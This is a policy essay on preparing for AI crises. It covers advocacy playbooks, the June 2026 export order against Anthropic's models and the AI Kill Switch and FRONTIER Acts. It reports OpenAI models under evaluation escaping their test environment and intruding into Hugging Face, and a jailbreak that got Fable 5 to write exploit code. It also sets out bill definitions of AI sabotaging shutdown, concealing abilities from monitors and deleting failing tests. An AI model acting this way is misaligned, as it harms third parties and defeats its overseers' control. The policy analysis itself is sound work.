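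Chatham House's example is a Montreal Protocol amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. A draft existed for years before countries adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. This shows that people can prepare a text well before countries agree to it. But no sudden crisis produced the agreement, and the negotiators were amending a treaty that already had members, a fund and trade rules, whereas AI has no such treaty.

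Governments would also agree beforehand on "red lines", the kinds or levels of AI risk they consider unacceptable. Crossing one would activate a protocol, such as a duty to report that somebody is using AI to design a biological weapon. Red lines save time only if governments can agree that somebody has crossed one. Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI companies' own thresholds differ and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has passed them.

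Chatham House wants AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to help settle such questions. Governments would give them a formal role in crises and the money to perform it. Some institutes already have agreements with leading companies but have limited resources. Britain promised its institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major AI companies spend in a week. The American institute now has a narrower mission, according to gabsherm.

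The institutes would still need governments to act on their advice. Chatham House therefore recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under specified conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations, subject to court review.

None of this amounts to a plan for a halt. Wilkinson and colleagues decline to say what good AI rules would contain, and some of their readers want rules that speed AI up. Their "kill switches" would shut down or pause AI systems in use, but companies could keep training new ones.

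Supporters of a halt could offer it as one of the modules. But states would have to agree on its main duties while drafting it, and the paper assumes that the United States and China will not accept binding limits now. The modular approach works better for duties that require little of states until a particular event occurs.

### Checklists for advocates

Advocates outside government have begun making their own plans. A memo from early 2026 urges people in AI policy to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important political issue, as COVID-19 did that year. Its author had asked colleagues who expected drastic change within two or three years what they would do then. They had few plans beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew.

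The memo tells each organisation to choose the one to three crises it considers most likely, list specific tasks for each, and update the list twice a year. The organisation should then work out what it would wish it had done beforehand, such as getting to know the aides who advise congressional committees and the White House. Some advocates reported that this kind of planning helped them respond to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in July 2026.

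A separate guide to warning shots divides the response into the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month. An organisation should know in advance who will draft the public explanation, who will brief officials, and which respected outsiders will support it. It should also know which policy to request, which bad ideas to rebut, and which foreign counterparts to call.

Officials will have other priorities in the first hours of a crisis. In a general crisis checklist, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR 2026) advises American officials to begin by confirming that embassy staff are safe and locating citizens in the affected area. Officials would probably ignore an advocate who called then with a treaty proposal, but might welcome one who could explain what the AI system had done.

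According to the memo, there is no time to think once a crisis begins, but most of its examples are people with long experience. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve in 2008, had studied the Great Depression as an academic, and Anthony Fauci had spent decades fighting epidemics before COVID-19. Similarly, the law on reporting cyber incidents, gabsherm's example, drew on more than 80 recommendations by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body created by Congress. Crises also differ in pace. More than three years passed between the stock market crash of 1929 and the New Deal.

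Advocates would also have to agree on what to ask for. *we should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning*, a short online post, warns that governments might choose a harmful policy, such as strictly limiting the release of AI systems while letting companies keep training them. One reader replied that limiting releases would reduce investment and so might slow development a lot. Another answered that the limits would also hide new systems from the public, leaving fewer chances to learn from their failures. Advocates could settle such disputes much more easily before a crisis than during one.

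There is also disagreement about which technical work to do first. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* compares the coming moment to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers made the main decisions in thirteen days. It predicts that an American president will seek a crude interim deal with China, with compliance checked through spies, satellites, inspectors and export data. The deal would allow time to develop better verification.

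The post estimates that fewer than 100 people now work seriously on verifying limits on frontier AI, and that a crisis might increase staff and funding a hundredfold or more. It therefore advises specialists to concentrate on tools that governments could use and trust immediately, and to leave elaborate secure hardware until later.

This conflicts with the advice to start early on whatever takes longest. More money would help, but designing, manufacturing and installing new chips takes time however many people work on it. Based on Gan's model, an interim deal could collapse before the better verification was ready. Most specialists could reasonably follow the post's advice, provided a few kept working on the slowest components.

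### Whether the first three days decide

The warning-shot guide sets a 72-hour deadline because, it says, leading news outlets largely determine within 48 to 72 hours of an incident whether people blame one bad company or see the incident as typical of AI development. It attributes this finding to research by Robert Entman and Shanto Iyengar, two scholars of political communication.

Both have studied framing, or how the choice of what to emphasise affects people's understanding of an event, but the relevant work does not establish a three-day limit. Iyengar and Simon studied coverage of the Gulf crisis that began when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and found that people who reported watching more television news were more likely to prefer a military response to a diplomatic one. This suggests that coverage can influence opinion, but the study didn't measure how soon an interpretation becomes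 fixed.

In *Blunders, Scandals, and Strategic Communication in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Entman and Stonbely compared news about September 11 with news about the 2012 attack on American diplomats in Benghazi, Libya. They found that politicians can promote or deflect a scandal without much regard for the evidence. Benghazi is a poor example of a quickly settled interpretation, because the government's first account, that a protest over an anti-Islamic video had turned violent, collapsed within weeks, and Republicans pursued the matter for years.

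Other research gives the deadline little support. A study of television coverage on September 11 looked only at the first eight hours, so it cannot show whether early interpretations lasted. A study of German media before and after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008 found that the same seven interpretations dominated throughout. The bankruptcy intensified the competition among them, and those with powerful backers and strong cultural appeal did best.

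If AI follows the German pattern, explaining the danger before an incident matters more than being the first to publish after one. *Best practices already exist* makes a similar argument and notes that some people in AI safety once expected evidence of deceptive AI to bring an immediate shutdown. Speed still helps because public attention fades within weeks, but the 72-hour figure is a guess.

It may also be unclear when to start counting. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology expects people to lose control of AI gradually at first. For such slow changes, the warning-shot guide suggests that safety institutes publish one prominent report every six months instead of a steady stream of worrying tests. It cites experiments in which people saw more urgency in records of whether a lake froze each winter than in a temperature curve.

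### What governments would need to be able to do

Much of the earlier work on AI emergencies started from a few detailed scenarios. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the American government would handle three: an AI system that escapes control after speeding up AI research, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who get round a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, worried employees do not know whom to tell. Wasil and colleagues recommended hotlines with expert staff, regular interviews with company employees, inspectors inside the companies, an emergency unit, drills, and written plans with specified triggers.

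China has added AI to its general emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the country's national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

Mengesha and colleagues tried a broader method in their August 2026 pilot. They borrowed capability-based planning from defence, in which planners look for abilities that would be useful across many possible futures instead of trying to identify the most likely one. They covered four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and collected scenarios across the eight possible combinations. The paper gives the total as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

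The researchers chose varied scenarios because a narrow set distorts a plan. Twelve of the 15 scenarios used to draw up an earlier American list of emergency capabilities were about terrorism, which skewed the list towards it.

Each capability in the pilot combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. The team asked whether a scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rated its effectiveness and side effects.

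The team rated 13 capabilities from a list of 65, and loss-of-control scenarios depended on up to 12 of those 13. As an invented example, suppose a government has a 90 percent chance of having each of the 12 ready, independently of the others. Its chance of having all 12 is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. With an 80 percent chance for each, it falls to about 7 percent. A well-organised government would probably be good at many of the 12 at once, which would improve its odds.

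The pilot also found that the gap between what a scenario required and what a government could supply without preparation was larger for loss of control (62 percent) than for biological threats (38 percent) or cyberattacks (36 percent), where existing agencies could do more.

All these figures are tentative. Twelve is the maximum, and scenarios of the same kind differed about as much as scenarios of different kinds. The team often had to rate things that no government has tried. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would require one person to make 1,820 assessments, each with up to five parts. The method also assumes a competent government and does not specify when that government should act.

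### One scenario or many

The pilot gives some support to both general readiness and specific plans. Getting institutions to work together was useful under nearly every strategy the team considered, but it was decisive in only 4 percent of scenarios. Containing a model already in use was decisive in 32 percent, more than any other capability rated.

A government could sensibly begin by naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking its contacts with companies and allies. These steps require few resources and no accurate forecast. But a halt also requires the legal power to shut down data centres and knowledge of where the chips are, which these steps would not provide. Those preparations may become harder to improvise. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) expect future AI risks to be less suited to ad hoc responses.

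Advocates face the same choice with fewer resources. One reader of the February 2020 memo imagined a freely available model that lets thousands of amateurs attack poorly defended organisations. Politicians might respond by banning open models and treat it purely as a security problem, without considering the risk of losing control of AI. A group that had prepared only for a runaway system would have little to offer. According to the memo, organisations will probably guess wrong about the crisis, but an imperfect plan is better than none.

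### Looking opportunistic

An organisation that publishes long-prepared demands hours after people have died may seem to be exploiting their deaths. The February 2020 memo warns that declaring a crisis too early could also damage other groups' credibility, but predicts that fear of this will make most people act too late. None of the playbooks estimates how large the damage would be.

The PATRIOT Act passed by large majorities even though critics recognised old FBI requests in it. But the Justice Department had official authority and access to Congress, while an outside group depends much more on its reputation.

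Advocates can reduce the risk by publishing their proposals and reasons beforehand, so that nobody can accuse them of inventing a danger to suit the news. They can also begin with requests that address what happened, such as better security after a model is stolen. Even if advocates held back, others would bring prepared demands to the crisis. AI companies will have requests of their own, and gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists.

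## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced AI systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone and restored them on 1 July. Congress had never passed a law for withdrawing an AI model, so the department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. The order was not a halt to AI development, because it did not forbid Anthropic to train new models.

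### Ninety minutes' notice

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, the law firm Spencer Fane reported in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down worldwide.

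Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the official reason for the order was a risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic thought the real cause was a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

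Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. The tested models included Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the Commerce Department had no power to switch off.

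Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down. The government's side comes mainly from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau. In July he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had good reason to worry about Mythos but much less reason to withdraw Fable.

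### Whether using a model is an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Officials have regularly used such letters to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick cited a rule on exports that could help foreign military intelligence and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

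Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why both were a poor fit. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that remote access to software is not an export unless the software itself is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked this power. The military intelligence rule applies to specific countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national.

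The government could reply that giving a foreign company access to a model effectively gives it a copy, because the company can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because export rules let US companies give foreigners the compiled version of a program, even though an engineer could reconstruct the source code from it with enough work. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts murky.

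Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. They also asked whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what criteria would decide when the order ended. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that such letters do not require one.

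Germany's reactor moratorium had much the same faults, and the courts ruled the Biblis orders unlawful. In the American case, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later, before any ruling. A few days before the order, a writer for Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any compulsory permit system without plausible statutory backing. But courts can do little about an order that lasts 18 days, and a company that wants its product back has good reason to negotiate.

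### The terms of release

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks in its models, work with officials on safety protocols for future ones, and report malicious activity promptly. Observatorio Global's *U.S. Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's* adds that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

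Anthropic's own list of commitments went further. The company will give government testers early access to any new model that advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It will also supply staff and computing power for government research. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government had already been testing Anthropic's models before release for nearly two years, so it is unclear how much of this cooperation resulted from the order.

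More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Other critics suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. One critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime and thought the administration wanted to hurt a company it disliked. The department did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether it had acted out of caution or to punish Anthropic.

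Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts.

### A voluntary framework with export controls behind it

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine their most advanced models before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models the order covers, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, but the White House withdrew it in May after Trump worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*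 (2026). The final order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

On 26 June OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

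Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June. Kessler's testimony supports them. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not.

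The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but refused to disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026) reports that large companies have read it and most open-source developers have not. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and in September received 132 pages that revealed very little (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). As of October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether companies may share them with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare). In early November the administration declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration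 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The government has a reasonable case. A model that can write working cyberattacks is dangerous in the hands of a hostile intelligence service, and Mayer Brown accepts that this worry had a factual basis. Congress could not have passed a law in an afternoon. The controls ended in less than three weeks, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised closer cooperation. Lutnick said of the result in September, "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Kessler told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

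This case is much weaker as a defence of secrecy. A developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, so officials have reason to keep the tests private. But they could publish the abilities that trigger a review, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests, just as chip export rules state the processor speeds they cover.

It is too early to call the arrangement lock-in, because AI models with strong hacking abilities are still a reason to review releases. The framework rests on an executive order that a later president could revoke, and several bills in Congress, including the AI Kill Switch Act, could replace it. But the arrangement could easily last. Officials can keep it going without a vote, unlike the temporary sections of the PATRIOT Act, and companies that know the secret rules have an advantage over newcomers. Conner fears that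 officials could start using their approval to dictate what models may say. That would extend the power beyond its original purpose, as happened with the FBI's access to business records.

### Radical optionality

Less than eight weeks before the order, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI published *Radical Optionality*, a strategy for governments that do not yet know what rules they will need. Winter and Bullock advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody can predict its abilities or risks. They also assume that governments will eventually have to oversee such a technology and will need years to prepare.

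Winter and Bullock's first priority is information. Companies would report safety tests and security measures to the government, auditors would check the reports, and the law would protect employees who disclose serious dangers even if their employer has broken no law. Winter and Bullock think this would burden companies very little. An abandoned American rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

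They also want governments to hire more experts, test models and protect AI companies from theft. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times CAISI's funding, and they consider even that far too little. They would recruit a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies and let agencies update legal definitions as the technology changes.

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They argue that when the stakes are this high, even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless is worth its cost. That reasoning works for salaries and testing laboratories, where the worst outcome is wasted money, but not for coercive powers, which can do serious harm when officials misuse them.

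Winter and Bullock recognise this and deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They point to the government's feud with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company. Those powers might be essential in a real emergency.

Winter and Bullock would leave the decision about what to forbid to a later government that will know more, whereas people who draft a moratorium decide in advance and then wait for the political will to enact it. They think a treaty banning frontier AI would be bad policy and is unrealistic in the near future, but they invite people who disagree to support their measures anyway. Supporters of a halt could accept most of these measures, because inspectors and whistleblowers would be useful under a halt too. MIRI's "Off Switch" also postpones the decision, but it includes the means to stop AI development,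 which Winter and Bullock's radical optionality mostly lacks.

The June order shows why that omission matters. With better testing, officials might have learned that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. But if the tests had revealed a real danger, officials would still have needed a legal power to act on it, and they would probably have used export controls again.

### Powers that officials abuse or never use

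Some libertarians object that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) concedes in a July article that he cannot rule this out, but expects a competent agency to benefit companies if public demand for regulation suddenly rises, because it could respond with narrower rules. Anthropic's experience supports him. The lack of rules did not protect the company from regulation, and left it with no published standard to meet or appeal to.

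Winter and Bullock propose oversight by Congress and the White House as the safeguard. The June order came from a member of the president's own cabinet, and Congress could question Kessler only after the controls had ended. Courts and automatic time limits would protect better against this kind of misuse.

Officials may also leave a power unused. As of July 2026, Kessler's bureau had added no names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, though it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget by 147 percent. Winter and Bullock want governments to act once it "becomes clear" that regulation is needed, but do not specify what evidence would make it clear. Experts disagreed even about whether the Amazon report was alarming, so a government that waits for certainty about a larger danger might wait too long.

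### The case against early rules

A specific restriction drafted early can also be outdated by the time anyone needs it. Winter and Bullock's best example is SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have taken a new law. Winter and Bullock also cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

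These examples are good evidence against fixed numbers, including MIRI's computing limits, but weaker evidence against early rules in general. Winter and Bullock themselves praise the Montreal Protocol, an early rule that its members could tighten.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht expects a gap, probably of years, between human-level AI and superintelligence. He thinks people will know enough to write sensible rules for superintelligence, and politicians will care enough to pass them, only during that gap. Detailed policies written today are therefore likely to address the wrong problems, and people may misunderstand them in the meantime. He would rather prepare for the upheaval that human-level AI could cause, including mass unemployment, conflict between countries with unequal access to AI, and governments that cannot keep up. Otherwise, a frightened or angry public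 might push politicians into disastrous choices at the worst time.

Leicht accepts that his argument does not work for people who expect AI to improve itself very rapidly. If the gap lasts only a few months, governments will not have time to learn and then legislate. His argument also applies more to the content of a ban than to the means of enforcing it, since a government can count chips without knowing what superintelligence will be like. He also warns that a sudden shock could come too late to give states the capacity to act, which is a reason to start building that capacity now.

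Early rules may also protect the companies already ahead. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues that standards should develop from industry experience, because licensing tends to become a barrier to new competitors. The framework seems to confirm this fear, but largely because it is secret. Open-source developers cannot prepare for a review whose terms they have never seen.

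A better draft could draw on both approaches. It would specify who may order a stop, what evidence they must show, how long the order lasts and how a company can challenge it in court, and it would let an expert agency update the technical thresholds. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president. In August the Institute for Law & AI published a statement in which Mackenzie Arnold, its managing director of US law and policy, similarly called for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident.

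## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would give the government emergency powers over AI models. They had written most of the text before the disclosure. Neither bill had become law by early December.

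The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The models had reached some internal datasets and service credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets on its platform.

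Covino and colleagues call the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own. They advise policymakers to see it as "a clear warning shot". It was mild, since nobody was hurt, but it allows a test of whether legislators use text that already exists.

### What was already written

The posted draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) has the chronology right, but its headline is wrong because the sponsors had only drafted the bill by then, not introduced it.

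The June order against Anthropic's models probably did more to prompt the draft. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut those models down.

The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require independent audits of AI developers. It is stamped 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, but much of it is older. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already put audits in a draft dated 2 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The same four colleagues supported both the draft and the later bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) shows their support for the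 draft. The audit provisions built on an Illinois bill, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

The June draft's table of contents lists no emergency powers. They first appear in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, whose file name is dated 21 July. The section on them runs to more than fifteen pages of rules on hearings, renewals and court review, which nobody is likely to have written in a day. The sponsors did finish in a hurry, though. The bill repeatedly refers to "subsection (l)" of a list of definitions that is numbered, not lettered.

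Other legislators had proposals ready. Moran had introduced a bill on incident reporting in June, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner had already proposed that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before release. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the audit bill's sponsors, asked for new language on containing AI models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

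| Proposal | Sponsors | Earliest known date |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Obernolte and Trahan | 2 June |
| Incident reporting | Moran | June |
| Orders to shut down a model | Lieu and Moran | 13 July |
| Government testing before release | Warner | Before 21 July |
| Emergency orders in the audit bill | Obernolte and Trahan | 21 July |
| Containment of models | Subramanyam | August |

The containment proposal addressed what had gone wrong most directly, and it was the only one of these proposals that clearly came after the incident. Legislators acted first on proposals they already had, as supporters of preparation expect. But introducing a bill requires very little political will, and the sponsors might have introduced both bills that month even without the incident.

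The people who had bill text ready were also sitting members of Congress. Five advocacy groups praised the Kill Switch Act the day it was introduced, so they had probably seen it beforehand, but that does not show that they wrote it. Scott Peters, a sponsor of the audit bill, did credit "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the June draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

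### What the Kill Switch Act would do

The Act covers AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. California's vetoed SB 1047 also had a $100 million threshold, but the Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security update its definitions every year, without a new law.

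Companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and milder measures such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or switching customers to an earlier version.

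The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
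- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

In a loss-of-control scenario, a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The Act gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting monitoring or shutdown, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A 2025 U.S. Senate bill had already defined the term.

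The definition is very broad because the examples do not limit it. A programming assistant that deletes a failing test to make faulty code appear to work has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

Before acting, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks that confirmation. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost $20 million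 a day, and other violations $2 million a day.

An order has no expiry date, though even the German reactor moratorium had one, and the Act does not specify when the secretary must lift it. The power to issue orders has no sunset clause either. The Act requires a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline for it, and companies' non-public information would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. These are serious omissions in a bill drafted a month after the government had withdrawn an AI company's products without publishing its evidence.

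The Act would also do much less than halt AI development. All the actions it lists concern running or using an existing model, so a company could shut down one model and keep training its successor. The secretary might argue that a pause in training was a "proportionate" response, but a court would probably require clearer language in the Act. The secretary could act only after an incident had happened, not on a warning alone. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot shut down other people's copies.

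### A bill that may not cover the incident

Lieu's office said that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the Hugging Face attack and the dispute over Anthropic's models, but that claim is doubtful in both cases.

The Act covers an incident only if it takes place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. The government could reply that the testing ended when the models left their test environment, since the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the Act does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase. Broadband Breakfast also reads the Act as covering only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models involved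 was unreleased. The text is unclear here because its definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing.

The Anthropic case fits no better. Amazon's researchers reported a way around a model's safeguards, which is not in itself a covered incident, so officials worried about it would probably still have turned to export controls.

The exemption for testing has a sensible purpose, because developers look for dangerous behaviour by provoking it and might look less hard if every discovery could bring a shutdown order. A better clause would protect a test only while its effects stayed inside the test environment. The sponsors could have added one in the ten days between the date of the draft and its introduction, including two after OpenAI's disclosure. Congress was similarly slow to fix the law that had hampered the Moussaoui investigation before September 11. Prepared text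 lets legislators act within days, but somebody still has to check it against what happened.

### Emergency orders in the audit bill

The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its duties increase with a developer's size. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire licensed auditors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Auditors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could then issue an emergency order.

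A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving special help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
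|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| When | After a covered incident | When a catastrophic risk is present or impending |
| What the order can stop | Running or using a model | Development, release or internal use of a model |
| How long it lasts | No limit stated | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| First review | Request to the secretary within 48 hours | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request |
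| Maximum daily fine | $20 million | $10 million per violation |

The power in the FRONTIER Act comes much closer to what supporters of a halt want. It can stop a model's development before any harm has occurred, and an order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the forbidden one. The safeguards are also stronger. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, every renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time, and the secretary must show at the hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. One weakness is that courts generally cannot review the initial 45-day order until a final one replaces it, so a short, unjustified order might end before a judge could review it.

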